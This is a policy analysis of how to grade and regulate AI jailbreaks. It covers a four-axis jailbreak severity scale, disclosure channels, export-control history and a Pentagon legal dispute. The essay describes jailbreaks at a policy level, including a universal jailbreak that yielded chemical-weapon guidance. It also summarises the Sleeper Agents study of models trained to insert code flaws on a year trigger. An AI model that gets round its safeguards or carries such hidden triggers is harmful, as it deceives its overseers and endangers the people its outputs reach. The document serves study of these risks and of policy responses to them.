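The margin also makes jailbreaks look more common. If someone tricks Fable 5 into doing a harmless code review that the classifier would normally block, that counts as a jailbreak. If a developer had set a narrower margin, its model would have done the same review for anyone who asked, and it wouldn't have counted. So a trigger that treats all jailbreaks alike penalises cautious developers, who could reduce their count by blocking less.

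### How the scale works

The CJS scale avoids this problem by asking what an attacker gains. A scorer rates each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low or zero score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond existing tools | The output is at the level of an expert, or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
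| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | The technique works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain is about hacking expertise, while ease of weaponization is about skill in using language models, so a jailbreak may take a very skilled prompter to run and still produce nothing an experienced hacker would want. Capability gain also takes reliability into account, so its score drops if most of the outputs are wrong and only an expert can pick out the good ones.

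Call the four scores *G*, *B*, *W* and *D*. The initial level *L* and the final level *F* are then

$$L = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } G = 0 \\ \text{band}(G+B+W+D) & \text{if } G > 0 \end{cases} \qquad F \ge L$$

where "band" converts the total into one of the five levels. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or public it is. Otherwise a scorer may raise the initial level but never lower it.

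Adding the scores may look odd, since a jailbreak that is twice as powerful and works on twice as many targets should do about four times the harm. But Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If each point multiplies the risk by some constant *k*, then adding points multiplies risks:

$$k^{G} \times k^{B} \times k^{W} \times k^{D} = k^{G+B+W+D}$$

On this reading, the stop rule is necessary because no total, however small, can represent zero risk. The rule also means that a one-point change in capability gain can have a large effect. Capability gain runs from 0 to 4, so a jailbreak that scores 1 on it and full marks on everything else is only three points below the highest possible total. If the scorer changes that 1 to a 0, it drops to the bottom of the scale.

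Anthropic gives three examples of when to raise a jailbreak's level. The jailbreak may have produced something severe enough to need a response by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. It may exploit something so basic to the model that a fix will take a long time. Or it may combine with other known jailbreaks into something worse.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of the published examples from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A prompt that produces a textbook SQL injection, an attack that enters database commands into a website's input box, is rated CJS-0 because common tutorials already teach the attack.

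### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic's main example is Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free library that many Java programs use to record events. An attacker could type a specially written string into a website's search box, and when the server logged the string, it would run the attacker's code. Apache, which maintains Log4j, released a patch on 10 December 2021, according to Rapid7.

Suppose that in December 2021 someone jailbreaks a model and it finds Log4Shell, and that no other tool or model can. The capability gain and the severity would both be high. But if the jailbreak worked only on that one vulnerability, it would score zero for breadth, and the total score might understate the danger. The first of Anthropic's reasons for raising a level covers this case.

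Now suppose the jailbreak happens today. The model does the same thing, but every scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

A zero means only that the jailbreak adds nothing to what attackers already have. The flaw itself can still do harm. IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* notes that Log4Shell remains one of the most commonly exploited vulnerabilities, because Log4j is inside so much other software that finding every copy may take years. By Mitchell's account, the scale also counts large savings in time and resources, so a jailbroken model that made such savings in breaking into thousands of unpatched servers would not score zero.

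### Amazon's finding, scored twice

The government has never published a CJS score for the jailbreak behind the June order. The score in the right-hand column below is inferred from David Sacks's claim that the technique gave access to Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities.

| Axis | On Anthropic's account | On the government's account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, because weaker public models found the same flaws and wrote the same demonstration | 3 or 4, because it unlocked abilities that no other public model had |
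| Breadth | Not scored | High, if it unlocked those abilities in general |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | Unclear, since officials have not described how much work an attack would take |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Low while Amazon kept the technique confidential |
| Level | CJS-0 | Well above CJS-0, perhaps near the top |

Almost the whole dispute is about the first row, which is a factual question that tests could answer. Arguing about whether the jailbreak was serious tends to lead each side to restate its position.

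Anthropic put the gain at zero, but its published tests have gaps, so the gain may have been small rather than zero.

Because of the stop rule in the July draft, even a small capability gain could matter a lot. Asking a model to review code and fix its flaws is easy to do and easy to think of, so if the gain were 1 rather than 0, the jailbreak could also score high on weaponization and discoverability. When Anthropic first outlined the four criteria on 30 June, it wrote that the capability score would be "low", rather than zero, if weaker models could do the same thing.

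### A capability test inside an exploit-based rule

The scale's first axis depends on the jailbroken model as well as the jailbreak. Anthropic's system card describes a critical jailbreak as one that is easy to find and weaponize and is universal "on a high-uplift model". The same prompt used on a weak model would be CJS-0. A government that used CJS-3 as its trigger would therefore have to measure the capability of the jailbroken model and of the alternatives open to an attacker. This exploit-based trigger would require more testing than a capability threshold, even though it sounds simpler.

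A jailbreak's score, like uplift, falls as rival models catch up. It also rises if the developer upgrades the model and the old technique still works. A regulator would therefore have to rescore every unfixed jailbreak after each major release by any company.

Lowering a jailbreak's score when existing tools offer the same ability makes sense for deciding whether to restrict one model, but it works badly across an industry. Suppose two companies' models can both write the same dangerous exploit once jailbroken, and no other model can. If each company counts the other's jailbroken model as an existing tool, both jailbreaks score zero and neither company has to fix anything, even though attackers would lose the ability if both companies fixed their jailbreaks. One remedy is to compare a jailbroken model only with what its rivals provide while their safeguards are working. Rivals without effective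 safeguards would still count in full.

### Who does the scoring

Developers currently grade the severity of jailbreaks in their own models. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that companies have a motive to understate severity because they like to advertise that their models withstand outside testing. Rich Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks as an independent researcher, and Adam Gleave runs the testing group FAR.AI. In FAR.AI's experience, companies listen to its findings but dispute how severe they are and decide by themselves when to fix them.

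Gleave and Barton-Cooper support the CJS scale, and a published rubric is a clear improvement on what came before. Through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic pays selected researchers for jailbreaks and grades them against an internal rubric, according to its "sole criteria and discretion".

The rule against lowering a level helps less than it seems to, because the developer chooses the four scores that go into the total. The rule stops a developer from arguing a high total down afterwards, but a company that wanted a low level would only need to score the capability gain as zero.

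Honest scorers may disagree too. If one person scores a jailbreak one point higher than another does on every axis, their totals differ by four points, which is the whole range of the capability axis. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting an independent expert hear appeals and requiring the company's leadership to sign off on any decision to overrule the expert. Publishing several scorers' independent ratings of the same jailbreaks would show how reliable the scale is.

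The levels don't yet commit any government to anything. Anthropic complained in June that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. They could use the levels to define one, but no agency has publicly said which level would justify an order like the one against Fable 5. Anthropic's own commitments are clearest for the most severe class of jailbreak, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. It promised to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of that class. A government would presumably want to act before such attacks began.

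### Jailbreaks that nobody reports

Jailbreaks can trigger restrictions only if officials or developers hear about them. Amazon's chief executive could raise his company's finding directly with the White House, but an independent researcher has far fewer ways to report one.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To take part, researchers must be accepted and sign non-disclosure agreements that stop them from discussing even fixed jailbreaks without permission. It is unclear whether these agreements allow a researcher to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

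Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google prefers users to report problems through its products, but the forms have no place to describe a technique. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to the email address SpaceXAI provides, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper got only an automated reply.

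Fear of lawsuits may explain some of this silence. A company that records a jailbreak report creates evidence that it knew about the danger, which a victim's lawyers could use to show negligence.

After the June order, Anthropic opened a better channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, through the bug-reporting site HackerOne. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the openness to outside pressure, because Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks involving weapons of mass destruction is still restricted even though the risk is no smaller.

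The unevenness creates a bad incentive if restrictions depend on reported jailbreaks. A developer that invites reports will have more known jailbreaks than one that ignores them, and will look less safe to a government that counts known jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would take in reports, grade them by one standard, tell every affected company at once and publish statistics. The CERT Coordination Center in the United States has handled software flaws in roughly this way since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of flaws in AI systems into that process, but it depends on developers choosing to respond.

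### What happened to the scale for software flaws

Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and has been the standard for nearly two decades. The most important difference is that a jailbreak's rating can fall over time. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification for version 4.0, has a group of "Base" metrics for qualities of a flaw that stay constant over time and across users, with separate groups for threats and for a user's environment. Log4Shell still scores 10, the maximum, on the version of CVSS that Rapid7 used, while a jailbreak that finds Log4Shell has gone from severe to CJS-0.

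A constant score is easy to write into a rule, but it gradually becomes a less accurate measure of the actual risk. A CJS level stays closer to the risk, but a company could go from complying with a rule to breaking it within days because its competitors changed what they offer.

The history of CVSS also shows the risk of attaching legal consequences to a severity score. US federal agencies long set their patching deadlines mainly by CVSS base scores. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that ranking flaws by CVSS severity alone was no better than picking them at random, because the score leaves out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and whether attackers can reach the affected machine. CISA has since replaced those requirements with a decision procedure that takes such factors into account. Security teams can also use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance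 that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

The CJS scale partly addresses this through weaponization and discoverability, but it has no axis for whether attackers are already using a jailbreak. Resilient Cyber adds that the scale ignores where the model is running. A jailbroken customer-service chatbot is a much smaller problem than a jailbroken agent with access to a company's live systems. That objection matters a great deal to a company deciding what to fix first, but less to a government deciding whether to restrict a model, because attackers can set the model up however they like.

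### Use and rival schemes by December 2026

Anthropic was still using the same four axes in September, when it reported that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. That is reassuring about the top level, but it doesn't rule out jailbreaks at CJS-3. The Frontier Model Forum's later severity scale could spread the idea to OpenAI, which belongs to the forum but was not among the companies Anthropic named as partners in its draft.

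Other schemes measure different things. 0DIN, a bounty programme for AI flaws, scores a jailbreak from 0 to 10 with a published formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*:

$$\text{JEF} = 10 \times (0.25\,BV + 0.15\,BM + 0.3\,RT + 0.3\,FD)$$

The first two terms rise with the number of vendors and models affected, the third with how many subjects the technique works on, and the last with how dangerous the outputs are. If each term runs from 0 to 1, a jailbreak that works on every model but gets 0.5 on each of the last two terms scores 7 overall. One that gets 1 on both of those terms but works on almost no other model scores about 6. The CJS scale could easily rank the second jailbreak higher, because help that every model gives adds little to what an attacker already has. 0DIN's formula is better for deciding how many companies to warn, and Anthropic's is better for deciding whether a particular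 model has become more dangerous.

MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, grades the model instead of the jailbreak. It measures how often a model answers safely with and without a set of well-known jailbreaks, and reports the difference. A regulator could use such a test to compare developers without waiting for anyone to report a new jailbreak, though it would miss jailbreaks that aren't yet public.

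Scale AI, a company that tests models, proposed in late November scoring the user's request and the model's answer separately, and counting the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure too. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that on 1,849 prompts seeking cyber misuse, every closed frontier model gave a violating answer less than 16% of the time, and the best two did so less than 1% of the time.

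The security body OWASP has a broader project, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which had reached version 0.8 by the time Anthropic published its proposal. It covers data poisoning and misbehaving agents as well as jailbreaks, and its founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the NSA and CISA. Resilient Cyber proposes moving the CJS scale there, because people will always doubt a scale owned by the companies whose products it grades. Its author is a founding member of the OWASP project and admits the bias, but the argument also supports moving the scale to any other independent body with enough expertise to check a claim that the capability gain is zero.

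## Earlier export controls on encryption and intrusion software

Anthropic's jailbreak scale dates only from July 2026, so nobody yet knows how well a rule based on it would work over time. Export controls on security software have a longer record, and officials later rewrote two of them. In the 1990s the United States restricted encryption products by key length, which is a capability threshold. In 2013 a group of states agreed to restrict certain tools for breaking into computers, which they defined by function.

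### Key length as a threshold

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so a key of *n* bits has 2<sup>n</sup> possible values. An eavesdropper with no cleverer method has to try them one by one, and each extra bit doubles the work. Going from 40 bits to 56 multiplies it by

$$\frac{2^{56}}{2^{40}} = 2^{16} = 65{,}536$$

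A computer that could try every 40-bit key in an hour would need about seven and a half years to try every 56-bit key.

Before 1983, every export of an American encryption product needed its own licence from the State Department, which treated encryption as a munition. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of a study for Congress, identifies two purposes behind the controls. Officials wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption, because it stops intelligence agencies from reading foreign messages. They also used licensing to learn about new products and influence their design. Under a 1992 agreement between the government and the software industry, mass-market programs could be exported under the Commerce Department's less strict rules if they used 40-bit keys and one of two named algorithms.

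Key length was about as clear as a technical trigger can be. A company knew the length of its own keys, and the State Department could check the product's encryption with a simple test. It sent the company some data and a random key, and the company encrypted the data and returned the result. The product qualified if the result matched the known answer. Tests of AI models are harder to interpret because the results depend partly on how many tokens the tester allows.

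Even then, the government didn't rely on key length alone. Products for banking transactions could use keys of any length, and American-controlled firms abroad could generally get licences to use strong encryption internally.

### How the limit aged

As computing gets cheaper, so does trying every key. If its price halves every *d* years, a limit that starts at *n*<sub>0</sub> bits has to rise after *t* years to

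$$n(t) = n_0 + \frac{t}{d}$$

just to keep the cost of a search the same. With a halving time of 18 months, a 40-bit limit set in 1992 should have reached 44 bits by 1998. The National Research Council's committee recommended in 1996 that the government make products with 56-bit DES, a widely used cipher, easy to export and raise the threshold periodically after that, Tech Monitor reported.

*Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, raised the limit to 56 bits for companies that promised to build or market "key recovery" products, which would let officials with legal authority read a user's data without the user's knowledge. Companies had to submit a business plan and meet its milestones to renew their permission every six months. Officials used the threshold to bargain over what companies would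 build next. In June 2026 Anthropic also made promises while its models were under export controls, though it offered early access and research support rather than a weaker product.

The executive order behind the 1996 rule also removed a useful safeguard. For products under Commerce's control, officials normally had to consider foreign availability, or whether buyers could get an equivalent elsewhere. Foreign availability is close to the "without" term in the definition of uplift. President Clinton determined that encryption exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed, and that officials couldn't disclose the facts or let courts review them without revealing classified information.

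Thirteen of the National Research Council committee's sixteen members held security clearances, and those thirteen concluded that the public could reasonably debate encryption policy without classified material (*Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, 1996). The secret details mattered for particular operations but were not central to the policy arguments. Much the same is probably true of the classified threshold in Executive Order 14409.

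In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, showed that 56-bit keys were no longer safe by finding one in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000. A machine that takes three days to try every 56-bit key could try every 40-bit key in about four seconds. Five months after the demonstration, the government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products.

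| Rule | What companies could export without an individual licence |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Mass-market software with 40-bit keys and an approved algorithm |
| December 1996 | 56-bit products, after a review and a commitment to key recovery |
| December 1998 | 56-bit products after a review; any key length for some users, including foreign subsidiaries of US firms and, in listed countries, insurers, medical users and online merchants |
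| January 2000 | Any key length for non-government users; widely sold "retail" products for any user |

(Countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism remained off limits under the later rules.)

Cheaper computing would have justified adding only about 4 bits to the limit by the end of 1998, but the government had added 16. Either the 40-bit limit was too low to begin with or something else was pushing it up, and probably both were true. Foreign products were one source of pressure. The committee thought export controls could slow the spread of encryption products but could not contain knowledge of how to make them. The 1996 rule, for example, controlled encryption source code on a disk but exempted the same code printed in a book, so a foreign programmer could buy the book and type the code in.

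By January 2000, American companies were worried that the European Union would let encryption move freely among its members and some other countries. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) promised that US exporters would not be put at a disadvantage if that happened. It let companies export encryption of any key length to private users, usually after a technical review. A company could start exporting 30 days after filing a complete request unless officials told it otherwise. For much open-source encryption code, it only had to tell the government where the code was online. Most products still needed a licence for sale to foreign governments, so restrictions now depended much more on who the user was. A follow-up rule that October, also titled *Revisions to Encryption Items*, removed the waiting period and the stricter treatment of government users for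 exports to the EU and eight other countries.

Officials wanted the controls to delay the spread of strong encryption, and the committee found that they had a "nontrivial" effect. But it also found that the controls had made strong encryption less available to businesses and other users inside the United States, even though the rules did not restrict them.

### Peter Swire's comparison

Peter Swire, a professor at Georgia Tech who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, compared the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models with these controls. He told Stokel-Walker that the administration had used export law but that "their real goal was to block use by everyone, Americans included". He also argued that banks and other critical infrastructure should scan their own systems with the best AI, and that the United States harms its own security if its allies' defenders can't do the same.

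The comparison is a good one for the harm to defenders, because in the 1990s, too, a rule aimed at foreigners left Americans with less protection. It is weaker evidence about motive. The encryption controls reduced security at home even though their explicit aim was to limit encryption abroad, so harm to Americans doesn't show that officials intended it. The effect on Americans was also much more severe in 2026. In the 1990s they could legally use strong encryption if they could find it, while nobody could use Fable 5 during the shutdown.

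### What the Wassenaar Arrangement controlled

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among some 40 states, including the United States and Russia, to coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. Members agree on a common list, and each writes it into its own law. In 2013 they added items connected with "intrusion software". Privacy International's page *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* describes the targets as surveillance tools known as spyware or "state trojans".

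Under the definition, software has to pass two tests to count as intrusion software:

- Its makers designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools such as antivirus software, or to defeat protective measures such as a browser's sandbox.
- It either extracts or changes data, or alters a program's normal course so that it runs someone else's instructions.

A software exploit that escapes Chrome's sandbox and runs an attacker's code would normally meet both parts of the definition of intrusion software. Debuggers and reverse-engineering tools are exempt.

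The list controlled the equipment and software used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, along with the "technology" needed to develop it, but not intrusion software itself. For a spyware company, the control applied to the system its customers used to infect and manage phones, not to the spyware that ended up on a victim's phone. This avoided criminalizing anyone who carried an infected laptop across a border. But the control on technology covered people trying to get a flaw fixed as well as spyware companies, because both need much the same knowledge to develop an exploit.

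### Why researchers objected to the 2015 US draft

The United States published its version in May 2015. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) would have required a licence to export to any country except Canada, with almost no exceptions. It explicitly covered network penetration-testing products that use intrusion software, and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". Officials would have refused licences by default for any item with zero-day exploit capabilities.

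Suppose a researcher in Texas had found a flaw in a German company's program and written an exploit to prove it was serious. Explaining the exploit privately to the company could have counted as exporting technology for developing intrusion software, so the researcher might have needed a licence before telling the company enough to fix the flaw. Export rules exempt published information, so the researcher could have avoided the problem by posting everything online, where attackers would have read it too. Under the rule on deemed exports, a researcher might also have needed a licence to discuss the exploit with a foreign colleague at the next desk.

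Defensive testing had the same problem. A penetration tester has to know whether a real attacker could get past a client's antivirus software, so a good testing tool is designed to get past it. Because the definition was based on what a tool did, the tester's tool was hard to tell apart from the attacker's.

The bureau received almost 300 comments. According to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), they made three main complaints: the definitions covered too much, licensing would burden legitimate security work, and the control on technology could "cripple legitimate cybersecurity research". The government decided it couldn't fix the draft alone because the problem was partly in the international text, so it went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate.

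### The 2017 amendments and the 2021 rule

In December 2017 Wassenaar published three significant changes to its controls on intrusion software. The entries for hardware and software now referred to "command and control" instead of operating or communicating with intrusion software. The new wording better describes a system for running a break-in. The control on technology no longer covered information exchanged to respond to a cyber incident or to disclose a vulnerability, such as by reporting a flaw to whoever can fix it. The third change exempted products limited to basic software updates.

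The second change would have solved the Texan researcher's problem. It made the controls depend on why someone was sharing the information, because the same exploit can be reported to the software's maker or sold to a spyware company.

The US rule of October 2021 went further in this direction. It put the tools on the control list but added a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which allows most exports without a licence. Under the current text, in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, whether the exception applies depends on a combination of the type of tool, the destination, the end user and the purpose. In the examples below, an American company sells a platform that generates and controls intrusion software and that the separate encryption rules don't cover.

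| Buyer | Planned use | Does ACE allow it? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security firm in Germany | Testing clients who have agreed | Yes | No restriction applies |
| The same firm | Breaking into a client's rival | No | Purpose |
| Bank in China | Testing its own network | Yes | Banks are favoured users |
| Private software company in China | Testing its own network | No | Destination, with no favoured status |
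| Israeli ministry | Testing its own network | No | Government user in a listed country |
| Israel's national incident response team | Responding to an attack | Yes | End user and purpose together |
| Any buyer in Iran | Any | No | Destination |

The favoured users also include insurers, hospitals and foreign subsidiaries of US companies. They overlap heavily with the users whom the Federal Register (1998) had allowed to receive encryption of any key length. In both cases, officials had identified buyers who clearly needed the technology and had little reason to misuse it.

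ACE is more lenient towards foreign employees than the June 2026 order was. An American company can generally share controlled hacking tools with a Chinese engineer in its California office if the engineer isn't acting for the Chinese government and the company has no reason to expect misuse. The June order barred Anthropic from letting such an employee use its models, even though most of what those models do has nothing to do with hacking.

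The purpose test applies if the exporter "knows" or has "reason to know" that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission. A seller can comply by checking customers carefully, but a customer who lies convincingly will still get the tool.

The rule drew 12 comments, compared with almost 300 for the 2015 draft. That suggests the changes had met most of the objections, though the bureau also gave people less time to respond. The bureau estimated that 120 of the 980 shipments made in 2020 under existing entries affected by the rule would need a licence, according to the Federal Register (2022). The 2015 draft would have required one for nearly every shipment to countries other than Canada.

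Some researchers still thought the exemption for vulnerability disclosure was too narrow, since they often share exploits without trying to fix a particular flaw. Others disliked having to check whether a collaborator was working for a government. The bureau kept that check because a restricted government could otherwise get the tools through an individual.

The bureau also closed a loophole. Products with certain encryption functions fell under the encryption rules, whose separate licence exception had no test of purpose. A seller could have evaded the test by adding encryption to a hacking tool. In May 2022, more than eight years after Wassenaar adopted the original controls, the bureau added the same test to the encryption exception.

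### What carries over to AI models

AI rules can't wait eight years. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models can finish alone would grow about a thousandfold in four years, the time Wassenaar took to amend its controls. So the committee's advice to build in regular increases applies even more strongly to a capability threshold for AI.

But raising an AI threshold carries a danger that raising the key-length limit did not. When computing gets cheaper, officials can allow keys one bit longer and still read messages at the old cost. A restriction on one AI model adds less protection once rival models catch up, which is a reason to relax it, but by then attackers have also become more capable. Officials may be right to lift a restriction that no longer helps, even though the situation is more dangerous than when they imposed it.

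Foreign alternatives make both kinds of rule harder to sustain. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former head of export administration at Commerce, lists encryption among several technologies for which strict US controls encouraged buyers to switch suppliers and other countries to develop their own versions. He thinks governments can't avoid this by finding exactly the right level of control, and that innovating faster has always been the better answer. Encryption supports his warning, but delaying strong encryption mostly kept protection from people who needed it. A short delay may be worth more for hacking models, because defenders can use the time to find and patch flaws, as Project Glasswing intended.

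A larger difference is that developers can withdraw a hosted model after release, because it stays on their computers. Once a company had shipped an encryption program on a disk, nobody could recall it, so officials had to decide before the sale. Anthropic shut down two models within five hours of receiving the June letter, and later changed Fable 5's safeguards for every customer at once. Officials therefore have a reason to allow a release when the evidence is unclear and step in if the evidence gets worse. But an unjustified order is also much more disruptive, since customers can lose a tool they already depend on.

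A developer's servers are an excellent chokepoint for cutting off access, although the R Street Institute argues that cloud services lack the physical chokepoints export controls need, such as serial numbers and visits to storage sites. The Institute is partly right, because servers are poor at telling customers apart, as a rule like ACE requires, unless the developer verifies who its customers are. A developer is better placed than someone selling a tool to judge a customer's purpose, because it can monitor what customers do after they sign up. Monitoring takes away some of users' privacy and covers only what happens inside the service. A developer can see a customer ask for an exploit, but it may never learn whether the customer sent it to the software's maker or used it in an attack.

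Defining a class of tool is even harder for AI, because one model performs many tasks. The Wassenaar entries cover software "specially designed" or modified to generate or control intrusion software. A spyware company's platform fits that description, but a general model that writes exploits, fixes bugs and drafts emails does not fit it well. If officials stretched the definition to include any model that can write an exploit, they would also restrict harmless uses such as drafting emails. Classifiers avoid this by sorting individual requests, but attackers and defenders ask for the same things, which is the problem that defeated the 2015 draft. ACE addresses that problem by making permission depend on who the user is and what the tool is for, and a developer that vets its security customers checks the same things.

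## Restrictions on named companies and countries of origin

Export rules for hacking tools now depend mostly on the buyer, but governments also restrict products because of who made them. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, and several governments have restricted products from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. The Anthropic dispute was not about hacking, but it is unusually well documented because the company's lawsuit made the government's internal reasoning public.

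### The dispute over military uses

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, then an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were only contractual, and Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon was using the model.

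In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for the first and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers didn't anticipate when they wrote existing laws. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that these concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department.

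Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which could force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the same company as either a danger to national security or essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump and Hegseth announced the penalties on social media, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March.

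### What the government barred

Hegseth relied on two laws to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Section 3252 of Title 10, which dates from 2010, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a sensitive military system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) is broader, covering "any person" and using "manipulate" instead of "subvert". Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, notes that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments.

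| Measure | What it barred | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post | Any federal agency's use of Anthropic's technology | Ruled unlawful retaliation in August |
| Hegseth's post | All business between Anthropic and military contractors, even if unrelated to the military | Ruled unlawful in August; the government conceded it had no statutory basis |
| Section 3252 designation | Supplying national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | Set aside in August |
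| FASCSA exclusion | Claude in the Pentagon's information systems, including through contractors | Upheld in September |

The Pentagon told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic estimated that all the measures together would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### The argument about trust

The government's reasons came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour mid-operation. He cited as evidence of bad faith the company's statements to the press and the fact that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes media reports that the operation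 was the January raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

Anthropic replied that it can't change a model or shut it down once the Pentagon has installed it, because it has no access to it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter future versions before delivery.

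This second argument is harder to dismiss. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version, but tests can miss behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. In a 2024 paper, *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

But any developer could do this, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's case depended on Anthropic being more likely than its rivals to try, and there was little evidence for that. A company planning sabotage would more likely have signed the contract and kept quiet than argued with the Pentagon in public.

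The Pentagon's better argument is about reliability. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical tool reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier. Nobody disputed the Pentagon's right to do so, and Anthropic had offered to help with the switch. The uncertainty is a weaker reason to exclude Anthropic from contractors' work too, although the Pentagon would have had trouble checking how each contractor used Claude.

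### Two courts, two answers

Challenges under FASCSA go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic sued both there and in California on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures challenged in the California case on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the FASCSA exclusion, so that label remained in force for months while the other was suspended. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing the military's AI supply during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

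On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had punished the company for protected speech, denied it a hearing beforehand and misapplied section 3252, which she read as targeting covert sabotage rather than open disagreement over a contract. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael had cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memo as a reason its risk had grown. The day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

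The Pentagon had also skipped safeguards in the law. Hegseth told Congress that no less intrusive measure would work but never discussed any. The department's regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it instead.

A D.C. Circuit panel ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, which requires no bad motive. The court said the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". On that reading, Anthropic fitted the definition because it shapes each new version through training. The majority also held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy. It found any failure to give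 advance notice harmless, since Anthropic had put its case afterwards and lost.

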